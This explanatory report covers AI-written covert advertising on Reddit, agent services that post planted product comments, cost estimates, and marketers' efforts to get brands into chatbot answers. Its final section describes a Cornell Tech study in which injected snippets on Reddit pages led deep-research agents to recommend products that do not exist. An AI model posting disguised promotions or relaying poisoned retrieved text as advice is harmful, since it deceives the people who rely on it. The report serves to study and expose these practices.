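# AI-Generated Comments as Covert Advertising, and the Future of Human Discussion Online

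## What is covert advertising in a comment section?

Covert advertising in a comment section is the promotion of a product through comments that look like the opinions of ordinary customers but are posted by or for someone with an undisclosed interest in the sale. The practice is older than the internet, and it turns up wherever people compare products in public, including shop reviews, video platforms, and forums. Much of the recent reporting concerns Reddit, a discussion site where many people ask strangers what to buy.

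In 2026 a member of a skincare forum on Reddit asked whether anyone had tried a particular hypochlorous acid spray, a product people often use for acne. Mia Sato describes the thread in The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam*. One of the dozens of replies came from an account called Primary-Taro4254, which said it had not tried that brand but liked a similar spray from Honeydew Labs because it calmed redness and the National Eczema Association accepted it. The comment looks helpful on its own, but the account had posted similar praise for the same spray in other skincare forums and under threads about unrelated products. Another member posted a warning about "marketing bots", and a moderator then acted against the account and set a filter to hold later posts about Honeydew Labs for review. Neither the company nor the account's owner answered Sato's questions, so the comment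 is only suspected of being a plant. It is unknown who, if anyone, paid for it and whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Astroturfing, the broadest term for this practice, means making an organised, paid-for message look like the independent views of ordinary people, in politics or commerce. The name comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. In 1985 the American senator Lloyd Bentsen, responding to a large number of letters generated by insurance companies, said that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf. A sock puppet is an account whose operator pretends that it belongs to someone independent of them. Primary-Taro4254 would be one if Honeydew Labs or an agency ran it. A covert advertisement is promotional content that its maker disguises as an ordinary post or comment, without disclosing its commercial purpose. A planted comment is one that an interested party, or someone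 acting for that party, posts while hiding the connection.

Researchers need a more precise definition to count covert advertisements. *CHASM* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used two criteria to label several thousand posts from the Chinese platform Rednote. First, the author must clearly intend to promote a product or paid service for direct financial gain from the brand, which excludes rewards such as new followers. Second, the author must deliberately disguise the post as regular content, so a post labeled as advertising does not count. Both criteria depend on facts about the author that readers usually cannot see. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between covert advertising and genuine enthusiasm is subjective. Satisfied customers also praise products effusively, and readers can disagree about whether a post is a sales pitch.

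### Who wrote it, and who gains from it

Complaints about fake comments tend to treat two questions as one: whether a person or a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) wrote the text, and whether somebody is hiding a commercial interest in it. Any combination of answers is possible, so there are four cases.

| | No hidden commercial interest | Hidden commercial interest |
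|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote the text** | A customer describes a spray she bought | A paid shill praises the spray as if she had bought it |
| **A language model wrote or rewrote the text** | A customer has a chatbot tidy up her description | A marketing tool generates a customer who never existed |

A comment written with a chatbot can still be honest. Suppose a woman in Lisbon has used a spray for a month, writes three clumsy sentences about it and asks ChatGPT to put them into good English. The experience and the opinion are hers, and nobody paid her. Some forums would still object to the comment because AI produced the wording. According to Tech Brew, Reddit bans spam everywhere and has no blanket policy on AI text, but many of its individual forums require people to disclose such text or forbid it outright. Members may well want to read each other's own words, which is a separate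 concern from advertising.

Paid human shills can advertise covertly without AI. In November 2025 Pavel Beresnev, the head of a game marketing agency called Trap Plan, described in an article how his team had promoted the robot combat game *War Robots: Frontiers* on Reddit. Kotaku's *Company Used Fake Reddit Posts To Advertise Game, Then Deleted The Evidence* reports that staff played the game, recorded footage and made more than 40 posts, some written as if by a fan who had just discovered it. Beresnev boasted that most players "didn't even realize they were part of a marketing effort". After Reddit users noticed the article, it disappeared from the agency's site. Beresnev then told Kotaku that his team had used no bots or fake accounts, and that the game's developer had neither commissioned nor approved the posts. He described them as an experiment that would give the agency a case study.

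If his version is right, the campaign does not fit the criteria in *CHASM* well, because no brand paid for those posts. Players who took them for a fan's discovery were still mistaken, so a test based on payment is probably too narrow. The broader definition of a planted comment, which includes comments by anyone with an interest to hide, fits the case better.

Companies also advertise covertly through short videos posted in bulk. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes apps that recruit anywhere from a handful to dozens of people, have them open new accounts, and pay them to post hundreds or thousands of clips that look like spontaneous, often emotional moments.

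Disclosure can solve the problem even if the same people keep posting. Moderators of r/indieheads, a Reddit music forum, found four accounts within a week that they believed secretly belonged to record labels. The accounts had posted only about the labels' own artists. The moderators set up a verification scheme, and The Verge reports that dozens of labels have signed up to take part under their own names.

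Commercial services already offer the remaining case, machine-written text with a hidden interest behind it. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* reports that one of them, ReplyGuy, offers to use AI to promote a client's product on Reddit by automatically mentioning it in conversations.

This doesn't cover every kind of false comment. Someone who only wants upvotes can have a model invent a touching story about a rash that mentions no product. But the distinction matters in practice, because software that estimates whether a model wrote a passage can at best determine authorship. It might well flag the comment from the woman in Lisbon, but it would have no basis for flagging those from Trap Plan's staff.

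### How Reddit works

Reddit opened in 2005 and now has more than 120 million daily users in over 100,000 active communities (Birchall, 2026, *Reddit COO targets 1 billion users*). Each community, or subreddit, is a forum on one topic with its own rules and a name that starts with "r/", such as r/SkincareAddiction. A member posts a question, a link or a picture, and others comment beneath it. Anyone with an account can vote a post or comment up or down. The votes help decide what readers see first, so a recommendation with many upvotes tends to appear near the top of the thread and look like the view of the crowd. Someone who controls a few dozen accounts can post the recommendation and also supply some of its upvotes.

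Votes also affect an account's karma, a score shown on its profile. Android Authority, citing Reddit's help pages, explains that karma reflects votes only approximately; one upvote does not equal one point. Some subreddits block accounts that are very new or have little karma, to keep out bots and spammers. But karma measures popularity, and people can earn it on any subject. MakeUseOf's tips for collecting it faster recommend funny or unusual posts in the biggest subreddits, citing a photograph of a husky walking on water that drew about 32,000 upvotes. Karma earned from such a post does not make the account's later opinion on skincare more trustworthy. The profile normally also lists an account's past posts and comments, and that list exposed Primary-Taro4254.

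Volunteer moderators do most of the daily policing. They write a subreddit's rules, remove posts, ban accounts and set up automatic filters for particular words. Reddit does not pay them, and its chief operating officer, Jen Wong, told Birchall that moderators do not want to be on the payroll. Many subreddits prohibit overt self-promotion. A company can reach their members openly by buying promoted posts or running an account under its own brand.

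Many people read a thread without taking part in it. For years, people who want an honest answer from Google have added the word "reddit" to their searches, a habit that the writer Mike Riggs called "the Reddit hack" in the magazine *Reason* in 2022. *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem*, by Vijeh, explains the habit from the point of view of a man who buys a lot of Japanese kitchen knives. An ordinary search brings up affiliate pages, which earn a commission on what they recommend, whereas a stranger on a knife forum "has no reason to lie to you about a knife". 404 Media notes that the habit is common enough that Google acknowledged it when announcing that it would train its AI on Reddit posts. Reddit told The Verge that roughly 40 percent of its discussions are commercial in nature.

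Readers trust the stranger because they assume that nobody is paying for the comment. They cannot check whether the stranger has good taste in knives, or even owns one. A planted comment is worth money only while readers believe it is unpaid. Chatbots now draw on the same threads, which gives the advertiser a second audience.

### Shills before language models

A shill was originally a carnival worker who stood in the crowd and pretended to be an eager member of the public. The word was in print by the 1910s. Shills appeared online as soon as there were places for them to post. In 2006, a blog called "Walmarting Across America" described two enthusiasts driving a motorhome across the country and visiting Walmart stores. The trip was real, but Walmart was paying for it through the public relations firm Edelman. Reddit's founders also invented hundreds of users to fill the site because they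 were embarrassed by how empty it looked.

Reviews became a commodity in the same way. One business charged $999 for fifty fake book reviews and was making $28,000 a month soon after it opened. The US Federal Trade Commission accused the public relations firm Reverb of reviewing its own clients' games in Apple's iTunes store under names that made the reviewers look like ordinary customers, according to a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn. Reverb often took a percentage of the games' sales.

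People in China call paid posters a "water army" because they flood a site with comments. *Battling the Internet Water Army* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2011) gives an early description of the trade from the inside, as Chen signed up with a website that hands out posting jobs and did the work himself. When a public relations firm takes on a large job, it appoints a project manager and four teams. Trainers assign accounts and plan when and where to post. Posters, often students or unemployed people, earn 30 or 50 cents for each comment that passes a check, and nothing if a site's administrators delete it. A resources team gathers accounts in bulk and hires good writers to prepare templates. The fourth team stays on good terms with the administrators of the target sites, sometimes by giving them a bonus, so that the comments stay up.

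Covert campaigns could be large. In July 2009, someone posted an empty message on a Chinese forum for the game *World of Warcraft*, with a title telling a person named Junpeng Jia that his mother wanted him home for dinner. It drew about 300,000 replies in two days. A Beijing firm later said it had staged the event to keep the forum lively while the game was offline, using more than 800 people who posted from nearly 20,000 accounts, or roughly 25 accounts each.

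This kind of piecework leaves recognizable patterns. Chen and colleagues read comments on a public dispute between two Chinese software companies and picked out by hand 70 users who looked like paid posters. Of these, 79 percent had posted at least six pairs of near-identical comments, compared with 4 percent of the other 452 users. The suspected posters also tended to reply to others less. For 84 percent of them, replies made up no more than half of their comments, compared with 27 percent of the other users. The selection relied partly on spotting meaningless or contradictory comments, so it probably caught the sloppy workers and may have left some careful ones among the "normal" users. Even so, the figures give a fair picture of cheap human astroturfing at the time.

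### What language models change

A language model generates text one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well, and then train it further to follow instructions. To produce a comment, the program computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick is usually partly random, so the same request can yield a different comment each time. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser. Software gives the model the current state of a web page, the model outputs an action such as clicking or typing, and the software carries it out and returns the result, repeating until the task is finished. A marketer who uses a plain chatbot still has to paste the comment into the forum, but an agent can also post it.

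The most obvious change from the water army is the price. Work that earned a student 30 to 50 cents now takes a few seconds and normally well under a cent's worth of computing. Variety probably matters more. Posters paid by the comment have every reason to paste the same sentence again, and that repetition stood out in the Chinese data. With a model, twenty different wordings cost hardly more than one. A firm can also post in languages its staff do not speak and in the idiom of forums they have never visited. Given the whole thread, the program can reply to the original question, concede a point to a rival brand and answer a follow-up, which the paid posters mostly did not do.

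A model can replace the old firm's posters and template writers, but somebody still has to obtain accounts, get past the moderators and attract votes. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, whom Vijeh quotes, argues that models can also give an account a believable history of comments on diverse interests, which would make it "basically undetectable". A model can now write those comments easily, but the site dates each one, so building a three-year history still takes three years unless the marketer gets hold of someone else's account.

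A model has no experience of using the product either. Trap Plan's staff had at least played the game, but when a model writes "this spray calmed my redness," the detail comes from other people's comments or from the client's brief.

A moderator of the weight-loss forum r/loseit, whom The Verge calls Dan, says that ordinary people are careless about brands, and that someone with a new smartwatch may never mention which one it is. Advertisers use the product's exact name, include the keywords and stay positive. Better prose can make this pattern less obvious, but a comment still has to mention the product to be useful to the client.

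## How do language models produce fake product discussions?

To make a forum appear to recommend a product, a marketer needs accounts, suitable threads, comments that sound like they come from customers, votes, and sometimes a question for the comments to answer. A language model writes the comments for almost nothing and helps find the threads. It does little to provide accounts or votes, which account for most of the remaining cost.

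### The work, stage by stage

The first step is to get accounts. Most large platforms text a code to a new user's phone, so a fake account needs a phone number, and people can buy the use of one on a gray market. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports prices from vendors who cover more than 500 sites and apps. In the year to July 2025, verifying one account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom, and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply.

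Ordinary software can register the accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes a yearly test in which staff at a NATO-affiliated research center in Riga buy fake engagement for their own posts and watch how the platforms respond. The team opened accounts automatically on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X, but Facebook and Bluesky suspended the team's accounts at once.

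But a new account is of little use in subreddits that screen out newcomers. Jacobs reports in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* that the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and self-experimentation, describe "warmed up" accounts, which are often hard to flag because their posting histories look like an ordinary member's. The quick way to get such a history is to buy an aged account, and 404 Media found marketers openly discussing such purchases.

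Operators also have to replace accounts that platforms hide or remove. Researchers from the University of Zurich, who secretly ran AI-written accounts on a Reddit debate forum, said that 21 of their first 34 accounts were shadow-banned within two weeks. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from everyone else without telling its owner. In the NATO-affiliated test, which did not include Reddit, an average of 50.4 percent of the fake accounts had disappeared five weeks after the purchase, up from 13 percent a year earlier. Removal rates varied widely by platform, with TikTok removing 4 percent and the Russian network VKontakte 96 percent.

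Finding threads is easier to automate. A program can watch for keywords, which was possible long before language models, and then use a model to check whether the product would fit the thread. For example, if the keyword is "dry", the model can distinguish a question about skin from one about wine. 404 Media reports that marketers also look for older threads that rank high on Google and add comments to them. The rules of r/FoodNYC, a restaurant forum, specifically mention brands that comment on old posts, according to The Verge.

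In an analysis included in a report by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, the data company Cyabra found a similar shift between fake accounts from 2018 to 2023 and those from 2024 and 2025. The older accounts mostly posted on their own pages and boosted each other. The newer ones write short, relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers, where people are already reading. Cyabra's main example is political, but the same reasoning applies to a skincare forum, where a few well-placed comments can reach more people than hundreds that only other bots see.

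To produce a reply, the software gives the model the thread, some facts about the product and a description of an imagined customer, then has it write in that customer's voice. The customer's invented background provides a reason for the opinion, such as sensitive skin or a bad experience with a rival brand. Maya Adivi, a moderator of r/SkincareAddiction, told The Verge about dubious comments that begin with the writer admitting they had expected the product to be too aggressive, but then found it gentle.

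Whether a person still has to check the text depends on how much the client minds mistakes. A generated comment may contain the wrong price, a claim that a cosmetic cures a disease, or a mention of two children from an account that had none last month. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, thought that most propagandists who cared about quality would keep a human reviewer. Models have improved a great deal since, and the team in Riga showed in late 2025 that posts can be written and published without one. They put short descriptions of posts into a spreadsheet. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote the text, another service made the pictures, and a third program published everything from fake accounts on all seven platforms in the test. The test covered standalone posts, which are simpler than replies in a running conversation, and did not measure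 whether readers found them convincing.

An operator with several accounts can start the discussion as well as reply to it. Adivi described threads that open with something like "How does everyone keep track of their skincare routine?" and then fill up with comments that mention AI skincare apps. Other threads start with someone who keeps seeing ads for a brand and wonders what people think of it. In Jacobs's article, a moderator of r/biohackers gave a subtler example, a vague question about whether the hype around vitamin D is justified. Many members have strong views on that and reply sincerely, so the operator only has to add a mention or two of the brand.

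A language model can write every comment in a fake discussion, giving each participant a different tone and perhaps leaving one unconvinced. The accounts still have to look unrelated, and some of the participants may be real people. The r/biohackers moderators say that companies pay or otherwise reward people to take part. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) lists paid human accounts, bots and sock puppets among the methods of firms that try to get brands into chatbots' answers. One such firm advertises "an army of agents" that publishes blog content and Reddit posts, but its advertising is weak evidence of how much of the work people do.

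The last stage, voting, gives a language model nothing to write. An AI agent can vote, but only from an account that the operator has already obtained. Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026). The figure doesn't include fake votes that Reddit fails to detect.

### Five cases, from ReplyGuy to PepPal

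The public knows about these operations from people who sell the tools and from forum members who notice something odd. None of the following cases has public proof both that AI wrote the comments and that the company behind the product ordered them.

The clearest case of automation is ReplyGuy, a service that offered in 2024 to mention a client's product in Reddit conversations. In the demonstration that 404 Media describes, a customer enters a company name and web address, the dashboard proposes keywords, and moments later it lists replies under matching threads. ReplyGuy's website showed two accounts recommending a text-to-voice product called AnySpeech and another with a long comment about a debt consolidation program. Its founder, Alexander Belogubov, posted screenshots of other accounts. Customers could connect their own accounts, but by default ReplyGuy supplied these too, from what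 its site called a "pool of high quality Twitter and Reddit accounts".

Reddit had banned most of the example accounts by the time 404 Media looked at them, and a spokesperson said it would treat this kind of posting as spam or content manipulation, which its rules forbid. The claim that the posting was automated comes from the seller, and the visible accounts support it. Belogubov did not answer 404 Media's questions. It is unclear how many paying customers he has, and whether the companies behind the advertised products paid for those comments or he chose the products as samples.

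Astral uses an AI agent instead of a dashboard. In a video that its founder, Savannah Feder, published in January 2025, the agent logs in to Reddit through an ordinary browser, opens r/productmanagement, searches for posts about user research and writes a reply promoting a product. Gizmodo's *Oh No, This Startup Is Using AI Agents to Flood Reddit* explains that the agent works from screenshots of each page. Feder said she used a browser because Reddit and similar sites restrict automated posting through their APIs, the official interfaces for outside software. She also found the browser easier and cheaper, according to heise's *Astral*, which adds that nobody seemed to need to approve a comment before it was posted.

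*Horrendous New Startup Uses AI Agents to Flood Reddit With Posts* quotes the comment shown in Astral's video. In it, the writer claims to have "been using Probe lately" to interview users and adds in parentheses that they currently work with the company. Wilkins, who wrote the article, calls this a fake disclosure. If the tie to Probe was real, the comment was not covert advertising, because readers were told who stood to gain. It was still untrue, because the program that wrote it had not interviewed anyone. The video shows that an agent could do the whole job on one thread, but it is not evidence that agents were flooding Reddit, since Astral was in a closed beta with a waiting list at the time.

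Greenflux Blog's *Agentic Astroturfing Hits Reddit, UI Bakery Campaign Discovered* is one blogger's account of an alleged campaign to promote UI Bakery, a tool for building companies' internal software. The blogger looked at the most popular Reddit posts that had mentioned the product in the previous month. The top five all came from accounts that were three to six months old and had collected roughly 500 to 2,000 karma with a few cat pictures or British memes before posting about UI Bakery. The blogger noticed more than five such accounts, but Reddit had already banned some of them.

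He also gave the posts to ChatGPT, which found the same outline in nearly all of them: a frustration, a reason it mattered, a rival product that fell short, the discovery of UI Bakery, and a closing question to the forum. This is weaker evidence than the account histories, because many sincere posts about software follow that outline and he had no ordinary posts to compare them with. The histories suggest that somebody was coordinating the accounts, although he doesn't say how many regular members of these forums also have new accounts that mostly post cat pictures.

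He infers from this that the accounts were bots and the campaign was "agentic", but one person with a handful of accounts could have produced the same posts in an afternoon, with or without a chatbot. He says he isn't accusing the company, since a contractor or a junior employee might have acted alone.

A single account, Primary-Taro4254, posted the Honeydew Labs comments on r/SkincareAddiction in 2026. Its reply began with an apology for being unable to compare the two sprays, then gave the exact concentration of the active ingredient, 0.02 percent. Mia Sato, who reported the case for The Verge, left open whether the account belonged to the company, a clumsy marketing firm or an automated spammer. A program that reacts to keywords could have posted the praise under unrelated threads, but so could a person working through a quota. It is even conceivable that a competitor was responsible,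 since the comments led to a filter that holds back every mention of the brand.

Sato's article also describes a case where the marketer's role is clearer. Adivi learned of an agency that claimed to have "hijacked" r/SkincareAddiction to promote a little-known Korean beauty brand and rank on Google. She removed the thread the agency had used. The evidence of marketing here is the agency's own claim, which doesn't show whether a language model wrote any of the text.

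The last case is a thread on r/biohackers titled "LDL Still High on Reta + low carb diet". The poster asked for advice about their cholesterol while taking a weight-loss drug, and attached several screenshots from an app. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that after a number of comments, the poster edited the post to add a link to the app, PepPal Peptide Dose Tracker, saying "people keep asking". Any replies and votes from before the edit now gave prominence to a link that wasn't there when people responded.

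A moderator deleted the thread and told the author not to promote products they were affiliated with. The moderator believes the app's creators started the thread and used bots to produce particular sequences of comments. Moderators see a lot of this material, so their judgment deserves some weight, but 404 Media gives no technical evidence for either belief, and a user who likes an app and gets asked about it would make the same edit.

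### What 1,000 comments cost

Musser's model can be used to compare the cost of comments from paid writers and from a language model. If a writer earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *L* comments in that time, each comment costs *w/L*. Musser took wages and workloads from press reports about Russian propaganda offices between 2014 and 2022, where people earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote about 5 to 25 comments an hour. Each comment therefore cost $0.06 to $1.91, with an average of $0.44, or $440 for 1,000 comments. These wages are old and low, and a writer who earned $20 an hour and produced 20 comments in that time would cost $1,000 for 1,000 comments.

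AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its three GPT-6 models. If the model read 2,000 tokens of thread and instructions for each comment and wrote 100, then 1,000 comments would cost $0.20 for input and $0.05 for output, or $0.25 in total. GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model, cost a hundred times as much, so the same comments would cost $25. Models that reason at length before they answer produce more output. With ten times the output, the totals would be $0.70 and $70.

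A human reviewer changes the sum considerably. Musser assumes that a person can check a draft α times as fast as they could write one, and that a share *p* of the drafts is usable. If *IC* is the price of generating one draft, a usable comment costs

(*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*) / *p*.

Because *IC* is tiny, reviewing generated drafts is cheaper than writing by hand whenever α is greater than about 1/*p*. For example, if a reviewer works four times as fast as a writer, reviewing saves money when more than a quarter of the drafts are usable. If four out of five are usable, 1,000 comments cost about $138, nearly all of it for the reviewer's time.

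Estimating the cost of accounts and votes requires rougher assumptions. If each account posts ten of the comments, the operator needs 100 working accounts. If accounts fail at the rate the Zurich researchers reported, the operator has to open about 262 to get them. These would cost $68 at the average American verification price from the University of Cambridge. That price is an average across platforms, with no separate figure for Reddit, and it covers only new, empty accounts, so $68 is probably far too low for a forum that screens newcomers. The only available figure for votes is a seller's advertised price of two cents per upvote, cited in Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). At that price, twenty upvotes for each of the 1,000 comments would cost $400.

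| Cost of 1,000 comments | Paid writers | Model with a human reviewer | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | $440 | $138 | $0.25 |
| 262 new accounts | $68 | $68 | $68 |
| 20 upvotes per comment | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| **Total** | **$908** | **$606** | **$468** |

On these assumptions, replacing the writers with an unsupervised model roughly halves the total cost, and the share spent on text falls from almost half to less than 0.1 percent. The saving depends heavily on how many votes the operator buys. An operator who bought votes for only one comment in ten would pay $548 with human writers and $108 with a model, a saving of about 80 percent. In both cases, using a cheaper model would save almost nothing more.

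The table leaves out what happens after posting. If moderators delete half of the comments, the accounts and votes behind each remaining comment cost twice as much. The cost of the text also doubles, but that adds only 25 cents. Musser analyzes only the cost of writing, and notes that for some operations writing may cost less than maintaining fake accounts.

Comments can be far cheaper than this where nobody stops them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for fake comments on advertisements they had placed and received 17,442, or about €7 per 1,000, a price that included the accounts. These were the kind of comments spam bots post, which need neither a credible account history nor a place in a real conversation. Delivery varied widely by platform. After three days, Instagram showed more than three times as many comments as the team had ordered, YouTube and X about a fifth to a quarter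 of the order, Facebook less than 1 percent, and TikTok none.

Prices in the team's main test also suggest that enforcement makes fake engagement more expensive. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* lists what a standard package of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers cost on each platform. It was cheapest on Bluesky, at about €1.41, and most expensive on X, at about €12.08, closely followed by YouTube. After four weeks, Bluesky had removed none of the fake engagement, while X had removed more than half and YouTube over 40 percent. Seven platforms are too few to prove that enforcement raises prices, but sellers would probably charge more if they had to replace what a platform deletes.

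### Whether AI companies can refuse the work

The companies that run language models could try to cut off customers who use them to write planted comments. Musser noted in 2023 that some large developers already recommended publishing usage guidelines and building systems to enforce them. Planted comments are hard for such systems to catch because the request itself can be legitimate. A shop may ask for a friendly paragraph about its face spray, and the deception begins only when an account posts that paragraph as a customer's experience, on a forum that the company running the model may never see.

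Musser also calculated what monitoring would cost a propagandist, and found that it has little effect when capable open models are available, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. An operator who loses access to one company's service can switch to an open model. If that made text ten times as expensive, the 1,000 comments in the table would cost $2.50 to write.

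## Why do marketers plant comments for chatbots to find?

A comment in a skincare thread can now reach people who never open the thread. If someone asks ChatGPT or Google which face spray to buy, the answer may draw on that comment, because these systems search the web before they answer and often use Reddit. The person asking doesn't see the account's posting history or the reply from another member warning about marketing bots.

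Marketers call getting a product into chatbots' answers answer engine optimization (AEO) or generative engine optimization (GEO). It grew out of search engine optimization (SEO), which moves a website up in search results, and it need not involve deception. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a company as benign if it states its facts more clearly and adds legitimate citations, and as malicious if it invents statistics or endorsements. Some SEO specialists told The Verge that a brand no longer needs a link to its website because a chatbot can pick up a mention alone. That makes planted comments harder to spot, because moderators used to look for product links with tracking tags, among other signs.

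In late May 2026, the moderators of the supplements forum r/biohackers announced a ban on new posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, short chains of amino acids that some companies sell off-label or on a gray market. According to Koebler, the moderators wrote that "companies are using us for AEO", and they also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and heavy use of AI on the subreddit. The moderators can't tell from the posts alone whether a peptide seller wants to influence chatbots or to win customers among the forum's own readers. A thread like the one that promoted the PepPal app could serve either purpose. The ban also prevents members with sincere questions about peptides from posting them there.

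### From a thread to an answer

A language model without web access can't mention a comment posted last week, because the comment didn't exist when the model was trained. Web search makes recent comments available to the model. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. When someone asks for a gentle spray for acne, the software rewrites the question as one or more search queries, and a search engine returns candidate pages. A ranking program scores those pages for relevance and credibility. The software then gives the model the question and text from the best-scoring pages, and the model writes an answer from that material. Links to some of the pages appear as citations.

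Some systems give the model whole pages, while others give it only the snippet of about 25 words that a search engine shows under each result. A sentence of praise that would be a tiny part of a long thread can fill half a snippet.

The citations in a chatbot's answer show only a small part of what its search found. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above some search results. Through OpenAI's interface for developers, the search returned about 37 pages per question and the answer cited about three. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the uncited pages affected the wording, so a comment could conceivably influence an answer that doesn't link to it.

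### How often AI systems cite Reddit

OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both have deals to use Reddit's content, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Most counts of how often their products cite Reddit come from companies that sell citation tracking or marketing tools, and those companies gain when brands worry about their place in AI answers. These counts include Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs*, Promptwatch's figures in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), and Ahrefs' monthly ranking by Ong (2025), *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*. Of the four counts cited here, only the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues comes from university researchers.

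| Who measured | Period in 2026 | What the percentage is a share of | Reddit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | January–February | ChatGPT's citations in the US | 11.97% |
| Promptwatch, in Axios | July 18–August 7 | ChatGPT's search citations | 3.83% |
| Promptwatch, in Axios | August 14–17 | ChatGPT's search citations | 0.52% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | September | Gemini's answers to shopping questions, where it showed sources | 8.0% |
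| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | September | AI Overviews for shopping questions, where they showed sources | 35.0% |
| Ahrefs, in Ong | November | ChatGPT's US citations of its 50 most-cited sites | 6.2% |

These numbers can't be read as a trend because they were measured differently. If an answer has five links and one goes to Reddit, the September audit counts the whole answer, while Promptwatch counts one citation out of five. Ahrefs leaves out every site below the top 50, which makes Reddit's share larger than it would be among all citations. The sellers broadly agree that Reddit ranks high. Peec AI's *Reddit in AI search* put it first or second on every system tested in March 2026, and Semrush, an SEO company that Adobe owns, told The Verge that Reddit was the most-cited site in May across ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Mode.

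Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations then dropped in August. On August 8, the share of ChatGPT's background searches restricted to a single website had jumped from 0.37 to 16.8 percent. This change could explain the drop, though the timing doesn't fully fit, as Southern (2026) points out in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*, published in the trade publication Search Engine Journal. Promptwatch warned that a fault in its data collection might be partly responsible. Reddit's share fell much less on Google's products over the same period, by 11 percent in AI Overviews and 31 percent in AI Mode.

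The drop also seems to depend on the question. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name*, describes a case from the same month in which ChatGPT searched the past ten years of one subreddit's posts and took six of its eight citations from there. By November, Ahrefs again ranked Reddit second, behind Wikipedia, among the sites ChatGPT cites, although Reddit's citations had fallen by 32 percent in a month. Earlier figures moved just as much. Semrush recorded a sharp fall in ChatGPT's Reddit citations in September 2025. The marketing agency Tinuiti then found that Reddit's share across seven AI platforms grew by at least 73 percent between October and January, according to figures published by Search Engine Land.

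For shopping questions, the university audit is probably the best guide. In it, ChatGPT most often cited the review sites TechRadar and Tom's Guide, while AI Overviews most often cited Reddit. But AI Overviews with recoverable content appeared in only 38 percent of the searches, and all the requests came from the Netherlands. ChatGPT's sources also varied when the researchers repeated a question. On average, only 26 percent of the websites cited across two answers appeared in both. A marketer who plants one comment therefore can't count on a chatbot citing it, but the attempt may still be worthwhile when the text costs a fraction of a cent.

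### The Cornell Tech experiment

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech (2026), is the most detailed study of whether a planted comment can change an answer. A deep-research agent is an AI system that runs many web searches on a question and writes a report with citations. User-generated content is anything the public posts on a platform, such as Reddit threads, YouTube videos and Wikipedia edits.

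The researchers wrote 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps, Mexican restaurants and how to cancel a Comcast subscription. They chose topics where forum advice is useful and manipulation would be profitable, so the questions don't represent web searches in general. They gave the questions to three agents with public code, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated, and more than half of those user-generated pages were on Reddit.

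The same pages kept coming up for different questions. STORM retrieved 163 user-generated pages for at least two questions in the same topic, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. Pages recurred most for questions about canceling subscriptions and almost never for questions about weight-loss supplements. This repetition makes a single comment valuable, because whoever adds it doesn't have to guess how people will phrase their questions.

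The researchers simulated planted comments without posting anything online. For each agent and topic, they picked the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often, and had a language model write a short recommendation of something that doesn't exist. Whenever that page appeared in the search results, software running between the agent and the search engine added about 13 words to its snippet.

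In one run, the sentence added to a snippet from r/austinfood recommended a fictitious restaurant called Sol Azteca. When asked for the best Mexican food near Austin, Co-STORM wrote a report that named several real restaurants and then described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended", with a link to the Reddit thread.

An agent could name the invented product only if it had received the planted text. The chance of a mention is therefore the chance of exposure, meaning that the agent receives the text, multiplied by the chance of a mention once it has:

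P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure)

For Co-STORM this gives 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, so about 31 percent of its reports promoted something that did not exist.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the planted text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the product, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the product, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

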